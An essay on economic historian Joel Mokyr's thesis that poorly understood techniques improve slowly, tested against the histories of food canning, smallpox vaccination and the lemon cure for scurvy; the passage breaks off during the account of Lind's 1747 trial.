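# Joel Mokyr's thesis that techniques stall without an understanding of why they work

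## What Mokyr claims, and the terms he uses

Joel Mokyr is an economic historian at Northwestern University. Much of his work is about why technology in Europe began to improve continuously some time after 1760, when in earlier periods it had improved in bursts. People can make a technique work without knowing why it works, and for most of history they had to. But such a technique is slow and expensive to improve and tends to stay isolated, so Mokyr argues that innovation became continuous only once Europeans knew much more about nature. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded him half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics "for having identified the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress" (*They show how new technology can drive sustained growth*, 2025).

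The thesis tries to explain why steady growth is recent even though great inventions are old. The fifteenth century brought Europe the printing press, the three-masted ship and cast iron. Each then settled into a standard design, and improvement slowed to a trickle, according to Mokyr (2007) in *The European Enlightenment, the Industrial Revolution, and Modern Economic growth*. The inventions that opened the Industrial Revolution (spinning machines, iron smelted with coke, steam engines) could have stalled in the same way by about 1800. Instead, a second wave of improvements came after 1820, and more followed.

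Mokyr (2005), in *Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology*, puts average income growth before the change at 0.15 to 0.20 percent a year, with frequent setbacks, and growth afterwards at 1.5 percent or better. Incomes take roughly 350 to 460 years to double at the older rate and less than fifty at the newer one. The newer rate cannot be very old. British income per head was about $4,100 in 1890 (in 1990 dollars) and then grew at 1.4 percent a year. If it had grown that fast for the previous three centuries, it would have been an absurdly low $61 in 1590. Earlier growth came mostly from trade and better institutions, with technology a minor contributor.

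Mokyr argues that the inventions made before 1750 had such minor effects because even the best mechanics, farmers and chemists knew little of what there was to know about their own trades. He describes a world of "iron-making without metallurgy, farming without soil science, mining without geology". He admits that nobody has a good way to define how much "could be known", and he calls claims of this sort provocative and perhaps even irresponsible. The terms below are his attempt to make them less so.

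### The terms

Mokyr's basic unit is the *technique*, a set of instructions for producing a good or service, such as a recipe for bread. A technique is distinct from the objects it involves. In *Long-term Economic growth and the History of Technology*, a draft of the 2005 chapter, Mokyr (2003) gives the example of a piano, an object that the pianist, the tuner and the movers each handle with their own technique. A society's techniques together make up its *prescriptive knowledge*, its knowledge of how to do things.

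*Propositional knowledge* is knowledge of how nature behaves. A baker who has noticed that dough rises faster in a warm kitchen has some of it, and so does a chemist who can explain that yeast turns sugar into carbon dioxide. The distinction between propositional and prescriptive knowledge is roughly the one patent law makes between discoveries and inventions. An inventor could patent the diesel engine, but nobody could patent the planet Neptune, which existed before anyone found it. Mokyr borrows another test from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, which is that a statement about nature is right or wrong, whereas an action succeeds or fails.

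The *epistemic base* of a technique is the propositional knowledge it rests on. It is narrow when people know little about why the technique works and wide when they know a lot. Two bakers may follow the same recipe equally well, but if the loaf comes out flat, only the one who knows about yeast will suspect that the water was too hot. The *minimum epistemic base* is the least that a society must know before anyone in it can invent the technique. For leavened bread this is almost nothing, since a cook can discover the technique by forgetting a bowl of dough overnight. A *singleton technique* is one about which people know next to nothing except that it works, such as an unexplained household cure for hiccups.

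In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), Mokyr also defined a *macroinvention* as a radical new idea without a clear precedent, and *microinventions* as the small steps that improve and adapt existing techniques (recounted in Nuvolari 2026, *Innovation as economic history*). The telephone was a macroinvention and the redial button a microinvention. In his account, macroinventions depend heavily on luck and respond only weakly to prices and profits, while microinventions respond to both. Microinventions accumulate and produce much of the steady gain in productivity. Mokyr's thesis about understanding is mostly about microinventions.

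Mokyr uses two more terms to describe the knowledge in a society. *Tightness* is how confidently and how widely people hold a piece of knowledge to be true. The knowledge that a lid makes a pot boil sooner is tight, while knowledge about which of two diets will keep weight off for good is not. *Access cost* is the money or effort a person needs to obtain knowledge that someone else already has, such as the price of a call to a plumber. Mokyr cares more about the lowest access cost in a society than about the average. Most people would find Schrödinger's equations very hard to learn, but an advanced student of quantum mechanics can get at them easily, and a firm that needs them can hire the student.

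The last term is the *feedback loop*, a state in which growth in propositional knowledge makes work on techniques more productive, and vice versa. A cook who buys a thermometer learns at what temperature sugar turns to caramel, and then writes better recipes. *The Past and Future of Innovation* (Mokyr 2025), the slides for his Nobel lecture, puts this loop at the centre of the theory and includes the microscope as an example. In 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister, an amateur optician, found a way of combining lenses that cut average image distortion from 19 to 3 percent. Biologists could then see bacteria clearly, the germ theory of disease followed, and that theory led to many new medical techniques. Mokyr thinks that at some point in the nineteenth century this kind of exchange became strong enough to sustain itself.

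### Ten generalizations

The 2003 draft sets out ten generalizations about how the two kinds of knowledge relate. Five are about invention, three about use and two about improvement.

Every technique has a minimum epistemic base, which includes at least the statement that the technique works. Mokyr counts the list of working techniques as propositional knowledge because "this works" is a regularity of nature. Singleton techniques need nothing more, and people find them by accident or by trial and error. Other techniques have a larger minimum. He finds it hard to imagine any society discovering magnetic resonance imaging or computer-aided design software by chance, without its designers having any idea why it worked.

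Knowledge beyond the minimum makes invention more likely, because researchers waste less effort on things that cannot work. Alchemy is the standard example. Isaac Newton put serious effort into it, but by 1780 it was in sharp decline, and nineteenth-century chemists knew enough to see that looking for the philosopher's stone was a waste of talent. People also wasted effort on perpetual motion machines, which the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) lists beside alchemy. Mokyr adds that the base is usually narrow when an invention first appears and often widens afterwards, sometimes because a device that works for no known reason prompts people to look for the reason.

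The remaining generalization about invention is that a minimum base is necessary but not sufficient. The "necessary" half rules out nothing for a singleton technique, because the only required knowledge is that the technique works, and people learn that by having the technique. It excludes anything only where the minimum is larger, and Mokyr has a good example of this in eighteenth-century chemistry. William Cullen, a Scottish physician, lectured on chemistry to an audience that included outsiders from the chemical industry. He and his colleagues worked on purifying salt for the fish trade and on bleaching cloth with lime. Manufacturers wanted to know why colours faded and why some fabrics took dye more readily than others. Despite Cullen's ambition and his patrons' money, even the best chemists could not help the manufacturers much as late as 1790, because the necessary knowledge did not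 exist yet.

The "not sufficient" half of Mokyr's claim is easier to accept. Donald Boudreaux, reviewing Mokyr's 2002 book *The Gifts of Athena* for the Independent Institute, remarks that if sound propositional knowledge were enough, North Korea would be as wealthy as North America. Mokyr thinks progress also requires, among other things, artisans who can build what inventors draw, markets, investors, and governments that do not let threatened interests block new machines. He credits Britain's early lead largely to such conditions, and doubts that the British were much better at inventing or knew much more about nature.

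The generalizations about use loosen the idea of a "base" considerably, since they allow a base to be false. For centuries physicians treated patients on the theory that disease came from an imbalance of bodily fluids, or humours, and Mokyr counts that theory as the epistemic base of their treatments although doctors have since rejected it. This fits poorly with the rest of the scheme, because a false theory can be elaborate, and so "wide" if one counts propositions, without helping anyone improve a treatment. In the 2007 lecture Mokyr grants that reliability is important but ranks it below tightness. That ranking makes sense for explaining which techniques people adopt, but it is hard to see how reliability could come second in explaining which techniques they manage to improve.

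The person using a technique also need not understand why it works. People can take aspirin without studying the biochemistry of prostaglandins, though a chemist who wants a painkiller with fewer side effects may have to study it. The user does need what Mokyr calls competence, the unwritten knowledge required to follow any set of instructions. To follow a recipe, for example, a cook must know how much a cup is and when water is boiling. Even inventors can leave the theory to others if they can easily get access to it. Thomas Edison barely knew any science, but he knew what he was missing, and he employed people such as the mathematical physicist Francis Upton to supply it. Mokyr's thesis is therefore about what a society knows collectively and how easily its members can get at that knowledge.

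Tightness affects whether people use a technique, because they hesitate to adopt what they do not believe. This matters little when the results are easy to see, as when a laser printer outperforms a dot matrix printer. But in medicine and farming, people often cannot tell what works without careful experiments or statistics. The standard example, which the Nobel Prize background paper also uses, is Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century Hungarian physician who found that far fewer mothers died when doctors washed their hands, but could not explain why. His colleagues might have listened sooner if he had been able to show that hand-washing killed dangerous bacteria. A technique that visibly succeeds can also settle an argument about nature. In 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb declared that no flying machine would ever carry more than an insect. The Wright brothers' flights at Kitty Hawk persuaded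 nearly everyone otherwise, and research into aerodynamics grew afterwards.

### A base wider than science

Mokyr's definition of the epistemic base is much broader than scientific explanation. It includes recorded facts, tables and regularities that nobody can yet explain, Linnaeus's classification of plants, and Arthur Young's surveys of farm practice. It also includes the tables of steam-engine performance that engineers had by the 1710s, long before physicists had the laws of thermodynamics. Readers most often get Mokyr wrong on this point, and the official summaries of his work do not help. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits him with showing that self-sustaining innovation needs "scientific explanations" of why things work.

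Mokyr chose such a broad definition because historians had looked for the influence of seventeenth-century science on the machines of the Industrial Revolution and mostly failed to find it. Nuvolari describes a long-standing consensus that scientific insight played a minimal role, from which A. E. Musson and Eric Robinson dissented in 1969, citing cases largely from chemistry. Mokyr agrees with the majority that few of the important inventions came directly from a scientific discovery. Exceptions include chlorine bleaching, the lightning rod and the miner's safety lamp, though the lamp is doubtful because George Stephenson, a railway engineer with no comparable scientific standing, designed a similar one at about the same time as the chemist Humphry Davy. Mokyr therefore moved the question from science to what he calls *useful knowledge*, which is propositional and prescriptive knowledge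 taken together. That definition covers much more of what people did in the eighteenth century, when they were counting, cataloguing and classifying on a large scale and publishing the results.

This makes the thesis more believable as history but harder to test. Suppose a critic points to a technique that improved quickly although nobody had a theory of it. A defender can reply that the people improving it had excellent tables, and that tables count as part of the base. That may well be correct in a given case. But the width of a base has no unit, and if we judge it by how fast the technique improved, no case could count against the thesis. A fair test has to establish what people knew first, using their notebooks, manuals and arguments, and then look at how fast the technique improved.

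### Why improvement slows when the base stays the same

Mokyr's economic argument rests on his generalizations about how techniques improve. One is that a wider epistemic base makes microinventions easier and more frequent, because an inventor who knows why a device works can adjust it, find its faults and adapt it to new purposes. Since many inventions recombine or imitate existing techniques, easy access to the catalogue of what already works has a similar effect.

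Mokyr also compares the epistemic base to a fixed factor of production, such as a field of fixed size. A farmer who puts a second worker on the field gets more wheat, but a third adds less than the second did, and a tenth may add nothing. The field stands for what people understand about a technique, and the workers stand for the effort they put into improving it. As long as the base does not change, Mokyr writes, it "imposes concavity and possibly even an upper bound on innovation and improvement".

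That sentence contains two different predictions. Let $q(E,B)$ stand for how well a technique performs after people have put effort $E$ into improving it, with a base of width $B$. (The notation is a gloss on his words.) Concavity means that, with $B$ held fixed,

$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial E} > 0, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 q}{\partial E^2} < 0,$$

so that more effort always helps but helps less and less. An upper bound means that there is some ceiling $Q(B)$ with $q(E,B) \le Q(B)$ however large $E$ becomes. If $q$ grew like the logarithm of $E$, for instance, the curve would be concave and would never stop rising, but each further gain of a given size would take twice the total effort of the one before, or three times, or whatever the multiple happened to be. A country that kept training more engineers could go on improving such a technique for a long time without understanding it any better.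 Under a ceiling it could not. Mokyr's "possibly" leaves the matter open, and the 2007 lecture contains both versions: improvement of a poorly understood technique is "much slower and more costly", while the Industrial Revolution as a whole would have "ground to a stop".

Summaries tend to omit the second half of this generalization, which is that widening the base also brings diminishing returns for any one technique. Past a certain point, knowing more about the chemistry of bread will not make the bread much better. If so, growth cannot continue for centuries just through people understanding the same few techniques more deeply. New understanding must also lead to new techniques.

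Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable?* (2026) quotes the published text of Mokyr's Nobel lecture, in which he addresses the common worry that inventors have already picked the low-hanging fruit. He agrees that without advances in the understanding of nature, "eventually the picking will become leaner and leaner", but says that science supplies ladders to reach the higher fruit, which may be better. He also argues that growth from saving, trade and better institutions always meets diminishing returns, which he calls the curse of concavity. In his view, only growth from technology might escape this, and only if its base of knowledge keeps growing.

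Understanding why a technique works reduces the number of trials needed to improve it. Suppose a process has ten adjustable settings, such as temperature, time and pressure, and each can take five values. There are $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625, possible combinations, and trying them all at one a day would take more than 26,000 years. Someone who knows that only three of the settings affect the result needs to try only $5^3 = 125$ combinations, which would take about four months.

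The example somewhat overstates the benefit of understanding, because nobody without a theory would try every combination. A sensible tinkerer changes one setting at a time and keeps whatever helps. If the settings do not interact, that takes one starting trial and four more for each setting, or 41 trials for ten settings and 13 for the three that matter. Understanding then cuts the work to about a third, which would hardly explain centuries of stagnation. The enormous saving appears only when settings interact, so that the best temperature depends on the pressure and the best pressure on the time, and changing one setting at a time stalls before reaching the best combination. A narrow base should therefore do the most harm in processes with many interacting parts and slow or expensive trials, and much less where trials are cheap and the parts can be improved separately.

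The searcher does not need to know *why* only three settings matter. A reliable record that the other seven make no difference is enough, so an unexplained regularity can serve in place of a theory. But a false base shortens the search as much as a true one while directing it to the wrong place. If a fourth setting also matters, the 125 trials may never include the best combination, and the searcher cannot tell this from the trials.

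### An Industrial Revolution that stops

To show why the base matters, Mokyr imagines a history in which it stayed narrow. The inventions of 1750 to 1800 happen as they did. Spinners adopt throstles (an early type of spinning machine), ironmasters smelt with coke, and mine owners and manufacturers install steam engines that waste most of their fuel. Cotton replaces wool, wrought iron becomes plentiful instead of expensive, and steam takes over from animal and human muscle. Each change brings a large, one-time gain. Western economies then keep using the new techniques without improving them much, as they had done with the printing press and the three-masted ship.

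Instead, a run of improvements followed after 1820, most of them less famous than the inventions they built on. Richard Roberts built a self-acting spinning mule in 1825, and James Neilson introduced the hot blast in iron-making in 1829. Michel Chevreul's work on fatty acids let manufacturers make better candles and soap. The electric telegraph had arrived by the late 1830s. After 1830 British income per head grew at about 1.1 percent a year, although only about a third of that came from total factor productivity, the part of growth that economists cannot trace to more labour or capital. For Mokyr, this persistence separates the Industrial Revolution from earlier bursts of invention.

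The counterfactual is plausible, but it is an illustration, which Mokyr offers as something "easy to imagine". The dates are also a problem. By his own account, science proper did not decisively influence production until after 1870, and then only in some branches, whereas the improvements that kept the Industrial Revolution from stopping came forty or fifty years earlier. Chevreul's candles did rest on new chemistry, but it is harder to say what new knowledge of nature the self-acting mule relied on. Mokyr answers that understanding grew gradually over a century and a half, from almost nothing in 1750, and that in the early decades the tables, the catalogues and the habit of systematic experiment mattered more than finished theories. That may be right, but it makes the case for the 1820s and 1830s depend heavily on the broad definition of the base, and a historian who credits high wages,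 cheap coal or skilled mechanics can give a similar account of the same inventions.

### Three claims that can come apart

People usually accept or reject the thesis whole, yet it contains at least three claims, and different evidence bears on each.

One of Mokyr's claims is that people improve slowly and at high cost on narrow-base techniques, which are those whose workings are poorly understood. The natural test is to follow a single technique over time and see whether it improved faster once people could explain why it worked. The date of the explanation has to come from evidence other than the pace of improvement. The test also has to account for other changes in the same years, since better tools, bigger markets and more people working on the problem would speed up improvement with or without an explanation.

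Another is that narrow-base techniques do not lead to related ones. A recipe that works for unknown reasons gives little hint about what else might work for the same reason, so its users should have trouble adapting it to new materials and problems. A technique could fail this test while passing the first if its users improved it for decades by trial and error but never got a second technique out of it.

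The third claim, about whole economies, is that a wide and growing base made growth continuous after 1800. Case studies of single techniques cannot establish this, because even if they all supported Mokyr, the continuity might still have had some other main cause, as a number of historians believe. The claim could also be true even if some techniques improved quickly with hardly any theory behind them, provided those were exceptions and did not account for much of the growth. Testing it requires evidence on many techniques at once, and a measure of what people knew that does not depend on how successful their techniques were.

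## Food canning: a method that worked for decades before anyone knew why

Canning is a good first test of the thesis because people used it for about fifty years before anyone could explain it, and because its inventor wrote down what he thought he was doing. Nicolas Appert, a French confectioner, found in the 1790s that food sealed in glass bottles and boiled would keep for years. In January 1810 the French government awarded him 12,000 francs on condition that he publish the method. In *Useful Knowledge as an Evolving System*, Mokyr (2002) expected narrow-base inventions to reach "technological stasis fairly soon after their emergence", so canning should have stalled early and picked up once people understood it.

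### What Appert thought he was doing

Appert's *The Art of Preserving All Kinds of Animal and Vegetable Substances* describes the method's four steps in great detail. The cook puts the food in bottles, corks them tightly, boils them in a water bath for a time that depends on the food, and takes them out. Appert believed heat changed how food's constituents were combined and so slowed or destroyed its tendency to decompose. He also believed air was "a most destructive agent" and that success depended chiefly on the corking. He ordered bottles with a ridge inside the neck, squeezed his corks in a special press, and sealed wide jars with a paste of lime and skimmed-milk cheese.

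Appert's method was much more than a singleton technique. He had a general principle, forty-five years of experience in the food trade, and a list of boiling times for several dozen foods. He boiled small peas for an hour and a half in a cool season and two hours in a hot one, and sorrel for a quarter of an hour. But he chose these times partly to avoid overboiling, which ruined some dishes. When a bottle spoiled, he blamed a mistake in applying the principle, such as a bad cork, or carelessness in preparing the food.

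### From bottles to tins

Peter Durand, a London merchant, patented the tin can in 1810. Norman Cowell, in IFT's *More Light on the Dawn of Canning*, identifies it as English patent 3372 of that year and also found an Irish patent dated 16 October 1810. Google Arts & Culture dates the patent to 1811, and Mokyr, in a footnote about Britain's skill at applying foreign inventions, says Durand suggested tin-plated cans in 1812. A journal printed the English patent in September 1811 and Durand sold it in 1812, which probably explains the later dates. Cowell also shows that Durand was only an agent for the real inventor, a Frenchman named Philippe de Girard.

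In January 1811 Girard brought samples to Joseph Banks, the president of the Royal Society. Charles Blagden, a fellow of the society, tasted them and noted in his diary the explanation that the air inside the can loses its oxygen, leaving only azote (nitrogen), "which will not support fermentation of any kind". That April they opened more cans. All were good except two with faulty solder, which were very bad.

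So the evidence seemed to support the oxygen theory. Leaky cans do spoil, but they spoil because microbes get in with the air. Although the theory was false, canners who followed it were right to solder their cans carefully. But it gave them no reason to ask whether they had boiled a well-sealed can for long enough.

The engineer Bryan Donkin bought the patent for £1,000, according to Business Insider, and in 1813 he and his partners John Hall and John Gamble opened a factory in London. In 1818 the firm supplied the Admiralty with 23,779 tins of fifteen kinds of meat and vegetables, according to *Tinned Food*, a 1939 newspaper report in Papers Past. A Glasgow lawyer named Morrison, who patented a better cork in 1819 and refused to give up earthenware jars, went bankrupt.

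Canners made other improvements without knowing about bacteria. La Naucelloise's *Nicolas Appert*, a canning company's history of the trade, mentions a cabinet in which Donkin's firm checked its cans for spoilage. It also credits Raymond Chevallier-Appert, who took over Appert's business, with patenting an autoclave, a closed vessel in which steam under pressure gets hotter than 100 °C. Other canners dissolved salts in the water bath, which raises its boiling point. By the middle of the century, the trade had strong containers and several ways to heat them well above 100 °C.

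### The Navy's bad meat

In January 1852 *The Times* reported that inspectors at a Royal Navy depot had opened 2,702 cans of meat and found only 197 fit to eat. Stefan Goldner, who supplied the meat, had also supplied Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition, which had been missing for years. Parliament set up an inquiry.

Most of the scandal had little to do with ignorance of bacteria. Millar (2025), in *The Royal Navy's preserved meat "scandal"*, found that Goldner had delivered about 1.9 million pounds of satisfactory meat between 1844 and early 1849. The trouble came mainly from his 1850 contract. Untrained workers at his factory in what is now Romania mixed in offal, and others, angry about their pay, filled some cans with filth. Inspectors then condemned large quantities of edible meat because it contained tongue or heart, in breach of the contract.

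The inquiry's less sensational findings are better evidence of how well canning worked. On average, the Navy's ships condemned about 5 percent of all contractors' cans because of poor cooking, leaky seams, rough handling and rust. The Gamble name had been in the business since 1813, but the Navy condemned 46 percent of the 33,484 pounds of meat that Cooper and Gamble supplied for an Antarctic expedition that sailed in 1839, and 59 percent of the 86,543 pounds they supplied for an Arctic search in 1850.

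Witnesses also said that large cans failed more often, partly because it was hard to cook the meat in the middle, and they recommended a limit of six pounds. Donkin's cans had weighed up to twenty pounds. The Navy had found a useful pattern from experience alone, but a canner could not use it to work out how long to cook a six-pound can.

A properly made can, however, could last almost indefinitely. In 1926 a Liverpool bacteriologist opened one of Goldner's cans, which searchers had brought back from the Arctic in 1852, and fed the meat to laboratory rats. The rats thrived. The method could evidently produce sound cans, but canners did not know how to make it do so every time.

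### Why Pasteur's explanation was not enough

Around 1860 Louis Pasteur showed that microbes spoil food and that heat kills them. In his best-known experiment he boiled broth in flasks with long bent necks, which let in air but trapped dust. The broth stayed clear despite having plenty of oxygen, so the theory that canning preserved food by removing oxygen was wrong.

Yet canned food remained unreliable. MIT News' *Goldblith profiles mentor/colleague* reports that up to half of some packs still spoiled unpredictably in the 1890s, though this is probably the worst figure available, since the article celebrates the MIT scientist who solved the problem. To detect spoilage, canners tapped their cans and listened for a dull tone, a test that William Lyman Underwood described in an 1896 paper quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Black Lobster and the Birth of Canning*. Some cans, especially of lobster,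 went bad without swelling.

Underwood, whose grandfather had founded America's first canning company, went to MIT in 1895 for help with cans that swelled even after heating. He began working every afternoon with Samuel Prescott, a young biology instructor. They found that canned clams contained bacteria that form dormant, heat-resistant spores, according to MIT News. The spores survived 24 hours in boiling water but died in ten minutes in pressurized steam at 120 °C, according to IFT's *Two Happy Clams*. Underwood and Prescott then placed thermometers in different parts of the can. They concluded that every point had to reach the necessary temperature and stay there long enough, and they worked out treatments for different foods and can sizes.

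Most canners in 1895 still used open water baths, but Underwood's company already had equipment for steam sterilization, which Prescott recalled was "available and used by the firm" in a paper quoted by Food Quality & Safety. The firm did not know how much heat the middle of a can of clams needed. Many canners still did not believe, 35 years after Pasteur, that invisible organisms caused their losses, so in Mokyr's terms the knowledge was not yet "tight" in the canning trade.

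How quickly improvement followed the explanation of canning depends on whether the explanation is dated to around 1860, a generation before the improvement, or to 1896, shortly before it. One reason to prefer 1896, regardless of the pace of improvement, is that only the discovery of spores that survive boiling explains why a well-sealed, thoroughly boiled can might still swell. A canner who accepted that heat kills microbes would expect boiling to work and could go on blaming the solder for spoiled cans.

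### Working out a safe time

In the 1920s W. D. Bigelow and C. Olin Ball, two American food scientists, turned this approach into a calculation. It combines the rate at which spores die at each temperature with the temperature at the slowest-heating point in the can.

At a constant temperature, spores die by the same proportion in each equal period. The usual target is *Clostridium botulinum*, which can grow in a sealed can and produce a deadly toxin. At 121.1 °C, 0.21 minutes kills nine-tenths of its spores. Food scientists ask for twelve such tenfold reductions, and each 10 °C less makes the job take ten times longer. The time needed at temperature $T$, in minutes, is therefore

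$$t(T) = 12 \times 0.21 \times 10^{(121.1 - T)/10}.$$

At 121.1 °C this gives 2.52 minutes. At 100 °C the last factor is $10^{2.11}$, or about 129, and the time rises to 325 minutes (about 5.4 hours). A real can warms up gradually, so the canner divides the process into short intervals, weights each by how fast spores die at its temperature, and adds them up.

None of Appert's boiling times comes close to 5.4 hours. The last column below is calculated as if the food was at 100 °C for the whole stated time, and it excludes any microbes killed while the jars warmed or cooled.

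| Food | Time in boiling water | Tenfold reductions in botulinum spores |
|---|---|---|
| Asparagus | until the water boils | almost none |
| Part-cooked beef, mutton or fowl | 30 minutes | 1.1 |
| Boiled beef | 1 hour | 2.2 |
| Small peas | 1.5 to 2 hours | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Large peas | 2 to 2.5 hours | 4.4 to 5.5 |
| Modern standard | 5.4 hours | 12 |

Appert's food usually kept anyway, most likely because few of his jars contained hardy spores to begin with. About one botulinum spore in 165 survives an hour at 100 °C. If one jar in a hundred starts with a single spore, only about one jar in 16,500 still contains a live spore after an hour. But if every jar starts with ten, about one jar in sixteen does. A canner could therefore use the same recipe successfully for years and then lose a large part of a batch because the ingredients were dirtier. Prescott and Underwood traced the bacteria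 in their clams to the estuaries the clams came from.

Appert brought both currants and asparagus just to the boil. Currants are too acidic for botulinum to grow in them, but asparagus is not, and he had no way to see this difference.

Canners could certainly have found safer heating times by trial and error than they did, since nobody needs a theory of bacteria to put a thermometer in a can. But the size of the can, the temperature, the time and the type of food all interact, and spoilage may take months to appear. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one can in a thousand will spoil, a canner must store about 3,000 cans, find every one sound, and repeat the test for each food and can size. No factory could store enough cans to confirm that a process leaves only one spore in a trillion, which takes twelve tenfold reductions. Scientists instead measure how quickly spores die over a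 few tenfold reductions and assume that the pattern continues.

### How much the missing knowledge mattered

Canning kept improving for longer than Mokyr's 2002 statement would suggest. Between 1810 and the 1850s, canners replaced glass with tin and learned to heat food above 100 °C. The rule "heat it and keep the air out" was also enough for Appert to extend the method to soups, milk, medicinal plants and grape juice. But canning led to little beyond food. Heating surgical instruments to make them safe became an obvious idea only after people knew that heat killed germs, and the same knowledge helped Pasteur develop his vaccines.

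Canning spread slowly for several reasons besides ignorance. Appert's bottles were fragile, and he complained that large corks were expensive. Early tins were hard to open. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Goldner's Patent Preserved Meat tin* describes a soup tin from Franklin's expedition that someone had opened with a hammer and chisel, and a convenient tin-opener took about fifty years to appear. For decades the main customers were navies and explorers. In the United States the Civil War made canned goods popular, according to the National Museum of Civil War Medicine's *In the Can*. That was thirty years before Prescott and Underwood's work, so canning became a large industry before canners knew how to set a safe heating time.

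Demand and cost do not explain why canned food remained so unreliable, though. By 1895 the trade had tins, pressure vessels, many customers and a strong financial reason to prevent spoilage, yet Underwood's firm was still losing clams. Poor seals caused some spoilage throughout the century, but better solder would not have killed spores already inside the can. Prescott and Underwood solved the spore problem within a few years, using steam equipment canners already had.

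## Smallpox vaccination and the lemon cure for scurvy

Canners improved their method for decades before anyone could explain it, and they kept those gains. Two medical techniques of the same period turned out differently. Smallpox vaccination worked well and spread quickly, but no second vaccine followed for about eighty years. Lemon juice almost rid the Royal Navy of scurvy, but the Navy then switched to another juice without realizing it was much weaker.

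### What Jenner found

Before vaccination, doctors protected people from smallpox by scratching matter from a patient's sores into their skin, which usually caused a mild case of the disease and then lasting immunity. In *Innovations from the Levant*, Meyer traces this practice, known as inoculation, to the Middle East. Inoculation killed one or two people in a hundred, and the others could start an outbreak while they were ill.

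Country people in the west of England believed that anyone who had caught cowpox, a mild disease that milkers picked up from cows, would never get smallpox. Edward Jenner, a Gloucestershire doctor, asked local farmers about this, then tested it. In May 1796 he took fluid from a cowpox sore on the hand of Sarah Nelmes, a dairymaid, and put it into the arm of a boy named James Phipps, who caught cowpox. In July he inoculated the boy with smallpox, and the boy stayed healthy. Jenner repeated the experiment on villagers and his servants' children before publishing in 1798. Local farmers had used cowpox in the same way before him, according to RRCHNM, a history centre at George Mason University, but no medical practitioner had published on it.

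Jenner, in *Three Original Publications On Vaccination Against Smallpox*, complained that existing ideas about cowpox were "extremely vague and indeterminate", but his own were not much better. He thought the disease had started in horses and that one vaccination protected a person for life, but he did not know why it worked.

This ignorance did little to slow adoption. Within about five years doctors were vaccinating people across Europe and in North America. In 1803 a Spanish expedition sailed for the Americas with some twenty orphan boys, and its doctors kept the cowpox alive by passing it from one boy's arm to the next. Bavaria made vaccination compulsory in 1807 and Sweden in 1816. Vaccination avoided the hesitation that Mokyr expects over unexplained medical techniques, because any doctor could test it by inoculating the patient with smallpox afterwards, as Jenner had.

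### Eighty years without a second vaccine

Jenner had given doctors a way to prevent one disease, smallpox, using fluid from cowpox sores. Nobody knew what that fluid had in common with smallpox. A doctor who wanted to prevent measles the same way would have had to find a counterpart to cowpox without knowing why cowpox protected against smallpox.

Some people did extend the older practice of inoculation. In 1852 Louis Willems, a Belgian physician, began injecting cattle in the tail with fluid from the lungs of animals that had died of a contagious lung disease. The injections gave some protection, but the fluid carried the disease at full strength, and some of the cattle lost their tails or died.

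Louis Pasteur and his assistants found a better way to make vaccines in 1879 and 1880, while growing the bacterium that causes chicken cholera in broth. Hens that received an old culture fell slightly ill and recovered, and a fresh culture that killed other hens then did them no harm. Pasteur concluded that a weakened microbe can still make an animal immune. He could therefore weaken the dangerous microbe himself instead of searching nature for a mild relative of each disease.

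Pasteur applied the idea to anthrax by growing the bacterium at 42 to 43 °C. In a public trial in 1881, vaccinated sheep survived a dose of anthrax that killed the unvaccinated ones. That trial used a vaccine that his assistant Charles Chamberland had weakened with a chemical, so the bacterium could be weakened in more than one way. For rabies, Pasteur dried the spinal cords of infected rabbits. In 1885 he treated Joseph Meister, a boy bitten by a rabid dog, with injections made from progressively fresher cords, and the boy lived. Before 1900, other scientists made vaccines against cholera, typhoid and plague.

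Pasteur's own understanding had large gaps. He could neither see the rabies microbe, which is a virus, nor grow it in a flask. He did not know how the body becomes immune, and for a time he supposed that a first infection used up some nutrient the microbe needed. But he knew that each of these diseases had its own living agent and that he could change its strength. That part of the epistemic base was enough to lead him from one vaccine to the next, even though other parts were missing or wrong.

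Doctors also improved smallpox vaccination during the eighty years, without help from theory. From the 1820s they noticed that people vaccinated as infants were catching smallpox as adults, and several German states began revaccinating their soldiers. Passing cowpox from arm to arm sometimes passed on syphilis too. Doctors in Naples started growing the cowpox on the skin of calves instead, and the rest of Europe took up this "calf lymph" in the second half of the century. Vaccination therefore improved by trial and error but produced no related technique, which makes it better evidence for Mokyr's claim that narrow-base techniques stay isolated than for his claim that they improve slowly.

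However, there may have been no second vaccine for Jenner's followers to find. Cowpox, a mild disease common on farms, happened to protect people against smallpox, one of the worst diseases they faced. Sand and Ciapperino use Jenner's discovery as an example of the part luck plays in science. Such coincidences are rare, and one of the few later examples is a harmless turkey virus that vets have used since about 1970 to protect chickens against Marek's disease, a cancer. Even with a perfect theory of immunity, a doctor in 1820 might have searched for years for another mild disease that protected against a serious one and found nothing.

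The rarity of cowpox explains why Jenner's route didn't lead to a second vaccine, but not why nobody found Pasteur's method of weakening a disease sooner. In 1800 doctors already had the flasks, broth and hens it required. Chinese inoculators had long stored smallpox scabs for about a month before using them because older scabs caused milder illness. Nobody turned this into a general method, most likely because nobody knew that the scabs contained something alive.

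### Lind's trial

Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C, which the body gets mainly from fresh fruit and vegetables. The gums rot, the legs weaken, and eventually the patient dies. Scurvy killed more than half the men on two of Commodore Anson's ships in three months of 1741 (Chick, 1953, *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin*).

Sailors had known for well over a century that citrus fruit helped. When four English ships sailed for the East in 1600, the crew of one received lemon juice every day and stayed healthy, while 105 men on the other three died of scurvy. In 1734 the physician Bachstrom wrote that the only cause of scurvy was a lack of fresh vegetable food. He was right, but others blamed cold weather, sea air and salt meat, so the knowledge was not yet what Mokyr calls "tight".

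James Lind, the surgeon of HMS *Salisbury*, tested treatments for scurvy in May 1747. He chose twelve men with similar symptoms, housed them together and gave them the same basic diet. Each pair received a different treatment: cider, elixir of vitriol (dilute sulphuric acid), vinegar, sea water, a paste of garlic and mustard seed, or two oranges and a lemon a day. The fruit ran out after six days. By then one of the two men eating it was fit for duty, and the other recovered well enough to nurse the rest.

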